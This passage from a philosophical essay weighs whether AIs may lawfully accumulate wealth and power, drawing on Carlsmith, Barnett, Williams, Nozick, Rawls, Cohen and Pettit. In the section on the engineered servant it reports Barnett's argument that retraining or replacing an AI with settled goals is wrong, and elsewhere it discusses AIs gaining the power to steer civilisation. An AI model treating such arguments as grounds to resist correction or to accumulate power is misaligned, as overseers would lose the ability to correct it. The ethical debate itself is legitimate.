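Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two worries that people often lump together as a fear of AIs with the wrong values. The first is that AIs will kill people, rob them or overthrow their governments. The second, which is the only one the sect raises, is that AIs will gain the power to steer civilisation by their own values, and that the resulting future will be worth almost nothing.

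The first worry involves the ordinary rules of self-defence. If five people break into a woman's house to kill her, she may kill all five if she has no other way to survive. But she may not run over five people on the road, even if that is the only way to reach a hospital in time to save her life. Five people die to save one in both cases, but only the intruders are attacking her. The members of the sect are more like the people on the road.

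Carlsmith calls a preference about what other people do with things that rightfully belong to them a meddling preference. Wanting your neighbour to give up her stamp collection is meddling, but wanting her not to steal your stamps isn't. Objecting to the paperclips in the sect's warehouses also looks like meddling. Most theories that rank whole worlds as better or worse lead to such preferences, because your neighbour's stamp collection is part of the world. Robert Nozick made a related complaint about theories of justice that require wealth to fit a pattern. Carlsmith accepts that privacy has limits, and that it doesn't permit anyone to torture a child at home or a digital mind on a home computer. But these limits protect victims, and nobody is a victim of paperclips being stored in a warehouse.

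Carlsmith thinks turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from an attack. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, so competing for them is more like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land than like an invasion. Other humans may compete hard for them, but if they robbed or killed the sect's members to win, they would be the aggressors. He adds that the more value differences people accept as grounds for force, the more they invite violence or enforced uniformity.

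The size of the stakes makes this verdict harder to defend. Many people who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, so they would steal a car to save a city. Carlsmith concedes in a note that such views face a problem here, because the value of a well-used universe soon exceeds any threshold they might set. By that reasoning, humans should rob the sect. One possible reply is that stealing the car saves existing people from death, whereas taking the galaxies from the sect would mostly allow new people to exist. This reply works only if failing to create happy people is less bad than letting people die.

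Humans would also have options short of force. Carlsmith sets aside the question of why the political system lets the sect take so much. Since nobody owns the galaxies yet, a law limiting every group's share of them would take nothing from the sect. The other groups could pass such a law while the sect was still a minority, but they would need its consent once it held most of the power.

Carlsmith also accepts that respect for property and law does not guarantee even a minimally good future. Every conscious being might lawfully lose its property or be outcompeted, leaving no love or joy. He concludes that people who care about love and joy need enough power to preserve them.

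### The child and the engineered servant

Barnett's moral argument for AI freedom starts from the principle that a mind's freedoms should not depend on the material it runs on. The comparison between AIs and children who grow up and become powerful relies on this principle.

Barnett also compares AIs to genetically engineered humans. Suppose someone proposed to "align" these humans with their parents' wishes, so that they existed entirely to serve. The law would protect them from abuse but give them no independent life. If one developed a harmless wish of his own, such as collecting paperclips, his owner could replace him or forcibly rewrite his preferences. Most people would be horrified. Barnett thinks much AI safety research treats AIs in a strikingly similar way, and that the most obvious difference is the substrate.

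This case involves both overriding the wishes of someone who already exists and designing someone to be a servant, either of which might be wrong. An example in Carlsmith's companion essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, separates the two. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Choosing an AI's values before it has any would be similar. But Carlsmith notes that developers do not currently create AI minds from scratch, and that their training methods raise much more serious worries about brainwashing.

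Barnett's comparison is therefore strongest as an objection to retraining an AI that already has settled goals, and weaker as an objection to choosing carefully which AIs to create. It still has some force in the second case, because most people would think it wrong to engineer a person to love servitude, even though that person would never need correcting.

The comparison with children has a different weakness. A child grows into one adult, while an AI might run as millions of copies. A freedom that is safe to give each new adult may not be safe to give an agent that can multiply so quickly.

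Barnett favours extending freedoms to AIs gradually and restricting those that prove dangerous, because people have long experience of how children turn out but very little of how advanced AIs do. Barnett thinks the aim should be the mix of freedoms and limits that most improves the welfare of humans and AIs together. By this standard, the case for AI freedom depends on whether AIs have any welfare.

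### Whether AIs have interests

Barnett argues in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that future AIs will quite likely be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The argument draws on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Barnett adds elsewhere that consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests that it does something useful and might easily arise in AIs that behave similarly.

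The evidence from animals is suggestive at best. Animals share ancestors and are built from similar cells, so they may all use consciousness for a job that a machine could do without it.

Barnett's second argument relies less on consciousness. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, which holds that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. An AI with rich and coherent preferences could then count even if it did not feel pleasure or pain as humans do. But it is hard to say which preferences are rich enough. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, give the example of a chess program that weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board. The program is not conscious, and few people would think that beating it harms it. Barnett needs to explain what a more sophisticated agent has that the chess program lacks,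 and the most natural answer is conscious experience.

According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, many philosophers think consciousness is enough to give a being moral status. Others think it is necessary, and some think it is neither.

If AIs have moral status, their interests might outweigh those of humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use insects to illustrate the problem. There are about 10^19 insects. Suppose that each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that we owe every creature concern in proportion to that capacity. The insects would then count for as much as 10^13 humans, more than a thousand times the world's population. AIs could outweigh humanity in the same way if they were easy to copy.

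Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether to accept such conclusions or to reject the principles behind them. Barnett's standard could lead to similar conclusions, because if AIs were numerous enough, the policy that did most for humans and AIs together might leave humans with very little.

### Whether AI goals would have value

A being can matter morally and still want worthless things. The sect's members are people with full moral rights, but Carlsmith thinks their paperclips would waste the universe. Similarly, a conscious AI could build a world with hardly any consciousness in it.

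AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes orthogonality, the idea that being smart is different from being morally good. A very capable system could have very harmful goals, and a very dumb one could have good goals. If this is right, nobody can infer from an AI's intelligence that its goals will be good, but it does not follow that they will be bad.

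Barnett expects the goals of advanced AIs to be as diverse and complex as those of humans, and sees little reason to think they will all converge on something as dull as making paperclips. Carlsmith agrees that paperclips are a caricature, but thinks it is better to ask what today's training methods would produce in a far more capable system. He reports that Robin Hanson expects AIs to have roughly human values because developers will train them to fill roughly human roles. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too hasty. The bookkeeping agent, for example, fills a human role very well, but its goal is to simulate the weather on distant planets.

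The agent's simulations are also extremely complex, but they may still be pointless. A preference utilitarian could answer that satisfying the agent's wish is good in itself. Carlsmith gives other agents' preferences some weight too, but he rejects the view that only satisfying preferences matters, partly because it would count a sadist's wish to hurt someone as a reason to let him do it.

One commenter on Barnett's post, sceptical for another reason, argued that even if AIs have experiences, systems designed to be good tools are unlikely to be the most efficient way to turn matter and energy into well-being. Most future well-being might then exist in systems built to produce it. On this view, the value of an AI-run future would depend much more on what the AIs chose to build than on how they themselves felt.

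A fair comparison also has to consider what future humans will value. According to Hanson, human values have changed dramatically over history, mostly because of competition and economic change and much less because of reasoning. If this continues, people ten generations from now may have values that seem as strange to us as the sect's. The second worry would then also apply to a future run by humans. Carlsmith thinks Hanson may exaggerate, but accepts that if he is right, anyone who wants a valuable future has a reason to try to control the values of future people. He finds this uncomfortable. People who would rather avoid such control, but still want humans in charge whatever they come to value, need a reason that doesn't depend on how good those values are.

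### Loyalty to humans

Bernard Williams offers such a reason in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after he died in 2003. He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. He thinks humans are more important to us, and that we can act on that without apology. When people are trapped in a burning building, we send help because they are human, without asking how rational or self-aware they are. Critics such as Peter Singer would base moral concern on characteristics like self-awareness instead. Williams asks why those should matter more than being human, since if they matter because we value them, we value being human too.

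Williams also thinks that favouring humans differs from racism and sexism. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom thought it enough to mention someone's race, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such claim. Other animals also cannot take part in the argument, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how white people should treat them would already be prejudiced.

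AIs can take part in the argument, so this second difference does not apply to them. Williams considers a similar case in which intelligent aliens arrive, and he says that anyone who thinks the only question is how humans should treat them has seriously underestimated the problem. So it would be a mistake to use his lecture as a reason to ignore what AIs have to say.

In one version of the case, benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies plan to rid humans painlessly of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams compares the resisters to a people defending its culture against assimilation, and argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. He thinks a collaborator might have no way to object even if the aliens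 concluded that the universe would be better without humans. The only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right, even in the fantastic case where only removing humanity could prevent much greater injustice and misery.

Besides getting rich, these aliens set out to change how humans live. Loyalty to humanity is a good reason to resist that effort, but a weaker reason to stop law-abiding neighbours from prospering.

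In *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his former supervisor, Jeff McMahan objects that loyalty can justify extra help but not extra harm. A father has a stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger, but his reason not to kill the stranger is no weaker because the stranger is not his child. McMahan also thinks that more significant relationships justify more partiality, and that belonging to the same species is a weak tie, like belonging to the same race.

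The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that species is an arbitrary category. If we discovered that half of all people were made of silicon instead of carbon, we would probably not care much, so he concludes that species membership cannot be what matters. Grau (2016), defending Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that we would still think of the silicon half as human. In his view, "human" in moral thought is an everyday idea of the kind of being we are and does not depend on genetics or chemistry.

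If Grau is right, Barnett's principle about substrate does not refute Williams. Someone loyal to humans in this sense could welcome silicon people and still exclude the bookkeeping agent because it is not one of us. But "one of us" is a vague test, and people have often used such tests to exclude others. Williams acknowledges that group loyalties can lead to lies and violence, and some writers see resistance to AI competition as a form of nativism.

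McMahan's distinction suggests that loyalty might be a good reason to hire people, leave money to them, or avoid creating AIs that would compete with them. But it would not be a good reason to take property from a law-abiding AI that has moral status. Carlsmith draws a similar line between competing and attacking.

Carlsmith is less willing than Williams to favour humans as such. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely powerful AI should do what existing humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith argues that if AIs with moral status already share the world by then, their wishes should plausibly count too. He thinks it would be prejudice to exclude them merely because they are not human, and that if having different values were grounds for exclusion, it would also rule out many humans and, in the extreme, everyone except the programmers.

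### If the AIs are not conscious

The humans who like paperclips presumably enjoy having them. If AIs are not conscious, nobody would enjoy the AIs' paperclips, so a universe full of them would be an even greater waste. If it is also true that only conscious beings have moral status, taking the AIs' resources would not wrong them. Barnett's comparisons with the child and the engineered servant would fail too.

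Carlsmith is nonetheless unusually open to tolerating AIs that are not conscious. One reason is that our present idea of consciousness may turn out to be as confused as the idea of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If so, consciousness would be a poor basis for deciding who has basic rights. He also imagines aliens who decide that humans don't count because our minds lack some feature that theirs have. We would want them to respect us anyway, which suggests that we should be careful about applying such tests to others.

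He also points out that tolerance developed partly as a way for people with different aims to cooperate, and that the game theory of cooperation is the same whether or not the other party is conscious. This is a good reason to keep agreements with AIs that have something to offer or could fight back. It would give little protection to a powerless AI, or to powerless humans among unconscious AIs.

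Finally, he thinks that when we are this confused, we should err on the side of including too many beings in our moral concern. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a problem for this kind of argument when they discuss Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who recommends precautions for beings that might be sentient. Advice to be cautious is incomplete until we know which mistake we most want to avoid. Treating conscious AIs as tools could be a terrible wrong, but so much could also be lost if people gave up most of the future to AIs that feel nothing.

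Carlsmith's tolerance applies to how we treat what belongs to others. He is much more willing to focus on consciousness when deciding what to build with our own resources. By analogy, people could refuse to rob an unconscious bookkeeping agent and still leave it nothing in their wills.

If consciousness is not the test, something else has to explain why it is acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave. Carlsmith tentatively suggests considering how much of an agent something is, how sophisticated its thinking is, and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. He accepts that this idea needs a lot more work. The bookkeeping agent, which has served its clients well for forty years, would probably meet these criteria even if nobody ever knew whether it feels anything.

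## Whether justly acquired AI wealth could still be unjust

People who would tolerate a law-abiding AI may still doubt that it should keep everything it earns. A distribution of wealth is just under a historical-entitlement theory if it arose by just steps, no matter how the wealth ends up divided. Under an end-state theory, its justice depends on how the wealth is divided or how the distribution affects the people who live under it. Barnett's silicon robots, which lawfully come to own most of the world's wealth, seem to pass the historical test easily. Real AI systems might not, because the test also covers who built them and what they were built from.

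### Nozick's three principles

The philosopher Robert Nozick set out the best-known historical theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It has three principles. The principle of just acquisition covers how someone can come to own a thing that nobody owned before, the principle of just transfer covers sales, gifts and bequests, and the principle of rectification covers what people owe after someone has broken either of the other two. If everyone is entitled under these principles to what they hold, the distribution is just.

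Nozick compares just transfers of property to valid steps in logic, which always lead from true premises to true conclusions. The comparison fails in one respect. A conclusion is true if valid steps from true premises *could* have led to it, but a thief doesn't own what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him. Similarly, an AI that took people's money without asking could not justify this by showing that they would have agreed.

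Whether a distribution is just clearly depends to some extent on its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example in which three people have incomes of 4, 22 and 13. Before calling this just or unjust, most of us would want to know whether the first person is the second's slave and the third is the overseer.

Nozick's most famous argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is fairest, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people come in one season, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick argues that the new distribution is just because the original shares were just and everyone who paid chose to. People who stayed at home still have what they had. Anyone who wants to keep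 the shares equal must stop the fans from paying or keep taking the money back.

If an AI that writes songs to order for 25 cents each took Chamberlain's place, a million customers would again make it $250,000 richer. Chamberlain could play only one game at a time and retired at 36, but the AI could serve everyone at once and never stop. If eight billion people each bought a song a day, it would take in $730 billion a year. The size of the sum makes no difference to Nozick's argument, and neither does the seller being a machine, as long as a machine can own money.

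Nozick never worked out his principles in detail, which makes them hard to apply to unusual cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which a rolling pin rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen and the neighbour mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin still isn't his, because a just transfer seems to require the owner's informed and voluntary agreement. Similarly, if the trustees do not understand what they are signing, they have arguably not given the bookkeeping agent the money it spends on weather simulations. The spending could then be legal but still unjust by Nozick's principles.

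### Whether an AI can own its labour

Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, points out that the three principles don't cover the rights over their own bodies that people seem to start life with, which they did not acquire or receive from anyone. The theory therefore needs a further principle about who starts with which rights. This is a minor addition for humans, but almost everything in the case of AIs depends on which rights, if any, they start with.

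Nozick tentatively bases rights on the ability to shape one's life according to an overall plan, which he thinks is connected to having a meaningful life. He remarks that we would be very different beings if we forgot each day's events overnight. A chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations is rather like that, but the bookkeeping agent has pursued the same project for forty years. On this view, it might qualify for rights whether or not it feels anything. Vallentyne objects that Nozick simply assumes that rights protect choices. If they protect interests, infants and animals can have them, and an agent with plans but no welfare might not.

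Even an agent that qualified for rights would have been made by someone, and John Locke, whose theory of property Nozick builds on, thought that people generally own what they make. This seems to imply that parents own their children. Locke's main reply was that a maker owns something only if he understands and controls the whole process of making it, which parents do not. If that were right, AI developers would not own their models, because training produces abilities that nobody designed and that developers only partly understand. But Nozick notes that, by that standard, someone who plants and waters a seed would not own the tree either. He concludes that Locke's followers must instead show either that something about persons prevents their makers from owning them, or that the rules of property exclude the way parents make children.

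Woollard (2016) argues in *I, Me, Mine* that people usually own the fruit of their property, but not when that fruit is a person or a person's body. Applied to AI, this view implies that a developer who owns the chips and pays for the electricity would own the resulting AI unless it is a person, in which case it would own itself.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues on economic grounds that a party it calls the "Parent" should own an autonomous AI. Property with no clear owner is hard to sell, often stands idle and gives nobody a reason to maintain it. These are good reasons to have clear rules about who owns things, but they don't show that an AI is a thing, since clear title also makes a slave easier to sell.

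Under Nozick's theory, if the bookkeeping agent is not a person, it has no wealth and the firm's capital belongs entirely to the foundation. If it is a person, it has a large claim against the foundation, because the firm has used the agent's labour for forty years without paying for it. The law has allowed this because it treats AIs as property. Rectification might then require the foundation to hand over much of what it owns.

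Personhood would also limit what one agent could own. If it copied itself a million times, the copies would be persons too, and the original would have no more right to their earnings than a mother has to her daughter's. The copies might still pool their money because they had the same goals. Nozick's principles do not cover owners who divide, so it is unclear which of them would keep the original's savings.

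### Training data and starting capital

Just transfers of wealth produce a just distribution only if the distribution they started from was just. Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on Books3, a collection of more than 170,000 pirated books. If this wronged the books' authors, Meta may not be entitled to what it earned from the model, even if people paid willingly.

Libertarians disagree about whether copying a book wrongs its author, since the author still has the book. Nozick accepts patents because an invention would not exist without its inventor, but he would let anyone who independently invented the same thing use it. An author could similarly argue that nobody else would have written her novel. If she is right, copying it without her permission is unjust even where the law allows it.

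Compensation for such a wrong would be hard to calculate. Nozick's principle of rectification relies on the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice. Suppose $50,000 of the bookkeeping firm's original $1 million should have gone to authors. After forty years, they would have about $163,000 if they had invested it at the country's average growth rate of 3%, but $35 billion if it had entitled them to a twentieth of the firm.

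Some people argue more broadly that AIs would owe something to humanity as a whole because they learned from its language and science. Critics of Nozick similarly argued that Wilt Chamberlain relied on infrastructure that society had built. Jankovic and Block (2026) reply in *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* that this argument runs into difficult economic and philosophical puzzles. An obvious one is that everyone else used the same infrastructure, so it is hard to see why Chamberlain should owe more. But Chamberlain did not put the people who built the roads out of work. People whose writing trained an AI have a better complaint than his neighbours did, because they published it for others to read, mostly without expecting it to help build a competitor for their own jobs.

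Government favours are another possible source of injustice. According to a post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Chamberlain is a good example because his earnings involve no force, fraud, corporate welfare or favouritism. The post describes Wal-Mart as harder to judge because it has benefited from special tax privileges and the abuse of eminent domain, the state's power to force owners to sell. Nozick's minimal state would only enforce contracts and protect people against things like violence, theft and fraud. An AI firm that openly lobbied for a subsidy and won it would have gained the money lawfully, but not justly by his standards.

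Because tracing every old wrong is impossible, Nozick suggests that rectification may have to be approximate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a government could tax groups that have probably gained from past injustice and pay groups that have probably lost. If developers had wronged millions of writers in ways nobody could trace, even a libertarian could support taxing AI wealth to compensate them.

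### The Lockean proviso

Locke thought that people could take things from nature as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others, a condition Nozick named the Lockean proviso. Taken strictly, it seems to forbid private land altogether. Whoever takes the last free plot leaves nothing for the next person, so no one may take it. But then whoever took the plot before it took the last one allowed, which also breaks the rule, and so on back to the first farmer.

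Nozick adopts a weaker version, in which taking something out of common use is unjust only if the people who can no longer use it end up worse off overall. The owner can avoid this by compensating them. Neither losing the chance to claim a plot of one's own nor losing customers to a competitor counts as being worse off.

The proviso also limits what owners may buy. Nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, or take some and buy the rest. If every water hole in a desert but one dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes. Nozick adds that owners who act independently can still violate the proviso together. A thousand AIs that each bought a little farmland could therefore violate it without any of them owning much.

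Nozick expected this almost never to happen, because the more of a scarce thing one buyer acquires, the more the rest will cost. The rising price would not be much of an obstacle to AIs thousands of times richer than the people they bought from.

But the proviso sets a low standard. It compares people's situation with roughly how well they would live if natural resources had stayed in common use. Suppose an average person in that world would live on the equivalent of $2,000 a year. A tenant who had nothing left for food after paying rent to an AI would have a complaint under the proviso, but a tenant with $5,000 left would not, even if she used to have $35,000. Giving $2,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $16 trillion, about 0.2% of what AIs own in year 40 of the earlier example. The proviso would therefore forbid absolute economic disempowerment but allow relative economic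 disempowerment to become almost complete.

Nozick also treats different sources of wealth differently. He imagines a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals. The researcher may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because others can still get the chemicals and would have had no drug without him. An AI that grew rich by inventing medicines would be in the same position, but an AI that bought up power supplies would not. If someone finds a natural remedy in a remote place, Nozick allows that the finder's rights might weaken over time, since others would eventually have found it too. He suggests limiting what the finder can leave to his heirs. An AI that never died would leave no inheritance, so its rights would have to be limited to a number of years instead.

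Nozick thought the share of income from land and raw materials might show how much the theory of original acquisition matters. He cited an estimate of at most 5% for the United States. If robot factories eventually push that share towards 100%, as Trammell and Patel think they could, the proviso would apply to most of the economy.

It is also stricter about sunlight than about distant galaxies, because an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would take something everyone uses freely, while one that claimed an empty galaxy would take nothing anyone was using. How much of the universe an AI could claim is less clear. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and he finds no good answer in Locke.

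### Rawls and the worst off

Nozick was partly answering John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which starts from the rules of a society rather than from individual transactions. Under Rawls's difference principle, economic inequalities are just only if they are arranged to benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. The invented example below gives incomes in thousands of dollars a year.

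| Policy | Poorest humans | Poorest AIs | Richest AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs may own nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| AIs own and trade, untaxed | 15 | 5 | 400 |
| Rich AIs pay tax that goes to poor humans | 40 | 5 | 150 |
| Rich AIs pay tax that goes to poor humans and poor AIs | 12 | 12 | 150 |

If only humans count, the difference principle favours the third policy. The principle therefore allows AIs to own most of the economy, and would still do so if the richest AIs had $150 million a year instead of $150,000, provided no other policy left the poorest humans with more than $40,000. If AIs count too, the principle favours the fourth policy, because the worst-off group gets $12,000 under it instead of $5,000. The poorest humans would be better off under a policy that let AIs own nothing than under the fourth policy.

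Whether AIs are owed justice depends on why humans are. Rawls holds that justice is owed to beings who can form a view of what is good for them and who have a sense of justice. A sophisticated AI might meet both conditions. But Rawls and Nozick also assume that persons are separate, each with a life of their own, so a gain to one does not cancel a loss to another. It is hard to say whether a million copies of an AI with the same memories and goals are a million persons or one. If they are a million, a society that follows the fourth policy could owe each copy an income, even if there was only one agent the day before.

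Creating more poor AIs would make this problem worse. The difference principle covers how a society should share things among its members, but offers little guidance on how many new members to create. People who doubt they could share fairly with billions of AIs have a reason not to create them.

### Political liberties and background justice

Rawls gives priority to basic liberties such as free speech and the vote, so a society may not trade them away for higher incomes. He also requires political liberties to have what he calls fair value, meaning that people who are similarly gifted and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing government, whether they are rich or poor. Equal votes don't guarantee that chance if one side can afford all the advertising.

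This is a stricter limit on AI wealth than the difference principle. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls rejected even capitalism with a generous welfare state, because it lets a small class own nearly all productive property and so control much of politics. An economy in which AIs own 82% of the wealth and pay humans generous benefits looks like an extreme version of that system. It might be acceptable if strict laws on campaign money and media ownership kept AI wealth out of politics, but AIs would have an interest in changing those laws.

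Rawls's principle of fair value would protect humans much less if AIs were citizens, because it guarantees equal chances only to people who are *similarly* gifted. If an AI argued far better than any human, it could come to dominate public debate without spending anything, and the principle would give humans no obvious grounds to complain.

Rawls has another argument, which applies whether or not AIs are citizens. He holds that many separate agreements, each fair when people make it, can gradually destroy the conditions that made them fair. Suppose AIs buy 2% of the land still in human hands each year, always from willing sellers and at a good price. Humans would own 36% of their original land after fifty years and 13% after a century. The first seller could easily buy another home from a human neighbour, but a century later her great-grandchildren have to rent from AIs on whatever terms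 they offer. No single sale caused this, and no buyer or seller could have been expected to prevent it. Rawls concludes that taxes and other institutions have to correct the drift, so that individuals can go on making bargains without working out their effects on the whole of society. He calls the fair conditions these institutions maintain background justice.

In a footnote, Nozick accepts that someone who relies on such institutions might agree with much of what he says about Chamberlain. But he insists that the limits these institutions impose need their own justification, unless the limits result from people's voluntary actions.

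Rawls replied that fair institutions would not take anything by surprise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on this view Chamberlain is entitled to an income under known rules. If the rules include a 70% tax on windfalls, he earned $75,000, not $250,000. Libertarians answer that the rules cannot stay fixed, because people's skills and wants keep changing. A government that always wants to do its best for the worst off will have to keep changing its taxes, and each change will upset plans people made under the old ones.

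AI would make this objection stronger, because it might change the economy more in a year than earlier technologies did in a generation. A government could partly answer it by publishing a formula in advance. For example, a tax on land could rise by one percentage point whenever the human share of land fell by five. AI buyers would then know the terms before they bought anything. But no formula could cover everything AIs might invent, so some changes would still come as a surprise.

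### Whether enough is enough

Other philosophers think that if everyone has enough, it does not matter morally that some have more, as Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987. This view, called sufficiency, is the end-state theory most favourable to an AI-majority economy. It implies that nobody has a complaint if AIs own nearly everything but every human has a comfortable home, good medical care and time for their friends.

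Sufficiency requires more than the Lockean proviso, since $2,000 a year is not enough for a comfortable life. But very rich AIs could still meet this standard cheaply. An income of $50,000 for each of eight billion people would cost $400 trillion a year, or about 5% of AI wealth in year 40.

The answer changes if "enough" includes more than consumption. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that people need enough to take part in society as equals. In a town where AIs own the newspapers, the land and most of the businesses, a comfortable income might not be enough for people to do that. The amount people need would also rise as AIs became richer, so this version of sufficiency would limit inequality.

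The people in Kulveit and colleagues' cattle example would pass a simple sufficiency test on every day that the food arrives, even if they couldn't be sure it would arrive the next day. A more careful test would include security among the things people need enough of.

### Cohen's reply to Nozick

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (1995) challenges the Chamberlain example by arguing that the fans are thinking about the game, not about the power they are giving its star. A fan may be happy to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain without wanting him to end up with $250,000. In a society of equals, people might care enough about staying equal to want rules against such payments.

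Nozick said that people who don't buy tickets lose nothing because their shares stay the same. Cohen answers that what people can do with their money depends on how much others have. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) describes a case in which Chamberlain buys up all the apartments, charges everyone else rent, invests the profits and leaves his fortune to his children, who do the same. An AI would not need heirs to keep its fortune together. Cohen is especially concerned about children who are not yet born when the fans buy their tickets, and who will grow up in a society divided by class.

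A fan who dislikes this outcome still has little reason to refuse to pay. Suppose every fan values the game at $1 more than the ticket price, and that Chamberlain's wealth will eventually cost each of the million fans $2 in higher rents. A single ticket adds two ten-thousandths of a cent to each fan's loss. So every fan does better by going, whatever the others do, but when they all go, each ends up $1 worse off than if none had gone.

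Nozick thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to keep to an equal distribution voluntarily, because everyone would have to want it, know which of their actions would upset it and coordinate with strangers. He also expects large boycotts to fail, because members can profit by leaving. He makes these points in defence of a minimal state, but they also support Cohen, because fans who cannot protect themselves by refusing to pay have a reason to want a law.

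Libertarians reply that such a law would also bind fans who are happy to make Chamberlain rich, and would give the government power over all of them. Nozick compares a majority that decides how to use people's earnings to a master with 10,000 heads, and regards taxing those earnings as a kind of part-ownership of the people taxed. Freiman, in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, summarises Cohen's view that private property itself restricts freedom, since anyone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket will be forced out. Freiman argues against Cohen that private enterprise preserves liberty, and libertarians can add that Cohen overlooks the freedom that markets create.

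The objection that taxation makes others part-owners of the person taxed does not apply if the AI is not a person, just as a tax on what a tractor produces does not wrong the tractor. It would still apply to taxes on the humans who own AIs. The worry about government power is a better reason for caution, because the government of an AI-rich country could become dangerous too. But it doesn't show that people should leave the power with AIs, whom they did not elect and might not be able to vote out.

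Nozick's view of pre-emptive attack gives a further reason to let AIs grow rich. He holds that a country may not attack its neighbour merely because the neighbour is getting stronger and might one day attack, even if waiting will leave the country less able to defend itself. He considers whether the neighbour would still have to make a further decision to do wrong, as well as how likely the harm is. If the neighbour has already activated a dangerous device, other countries may act in self-defence even if the device has only a small chance of working. An AI that saves money and buys land has not yet wronged anyone, so on this principle humans may not stop it just because it could later abuse its position.

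Nozick's principle works less well for AI than for countries. If a developer trains an agent in a way that will make it seize power as soon as it is strong enough, it is unclear whether the agent still has a decision to make or is more like a device that is already running. The principle also protects developers less than it protects the agents they make. Releasing an agent that has a serious chance of robbing people is itself a risky act, and the harm can follow without the developer doing anything more. A government could therefore forbid the release without punishing the agent for growing rich.

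### Where the theories agree

Nozick and Rawls would both reject AI wealth that came from theft or fraud. Both would also object if AIs bought so much land and energy that people could no longer feed themselves, as would anyone who thinks that everyone should have enough. Nozick would say that the AIs never had a full right to everything they bought, while Rawls would say that the rules that let them buy it were unjust.

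Nozick and Rawls could also agree on some limits that people set early. In Nozick's theory, owners may attach conditions to what they give away. The bookkeeping firm's founder could have left her shares to the foundation on condition that it sell part of the firm whenever it held more than 1% of the country's capital. Rawls could support a tax or an ownership limit with the same effect, which everyone would know about before investing.

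Nozick and Rawls would disagree about imposing the same limit after the firm has grown. If the foundation owned 21% of the country's capital and had broken none of Nozick's principles, he would regard a new law forcing it to sell as a violation of its rights. If the law improved the prospects of the worst off and kept politics fair, Rawls would see it as the kind of adjustment every just society has to make from time to time.

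## Power that is lawful but answers to nobody

An AI that acquired everything justly could still have power over the people who need what it owns. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which traces its ideas to ancient Rome, think such power can make people unfree even if its holder never uses it. Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this view.

The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is largely free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master happy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, republicans reject both conclusions. The slave does as he likes only because his master permits it, and the master could start whipping him tomorrow. Republicans therefore understand freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power over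 you. Making the master kinder would leave him with the same power over the slave, so the remedy is to reduce that power.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, point out that slave owners in the American South and nineteenth-century husbands got much of their power from laws and customs. So even if an AI gains its power lawfully and uses it lawfully, the people under it may not be free.

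### When power dominates

Bales leaves open what makes power over people illegitimate. Pettit (2026) offers a test in *Domination and Subordination*. An agent dominates you in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will, by removing an option, penalising it or deceiving you about it. The test doesn't depend on how well the agent uses this power. Suppose an employer could fire you for criticising the government, but lets you say what you like at election time. You then speak with the employer's permission, which Pettit does not count as freedom.

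Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to make contracts with. These choices are protected well enough, even if imperfectly, when people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. Laws provide most of the protection, but social pressure can help, for example when a rich man knows his neighbours would shun him for bullying them.

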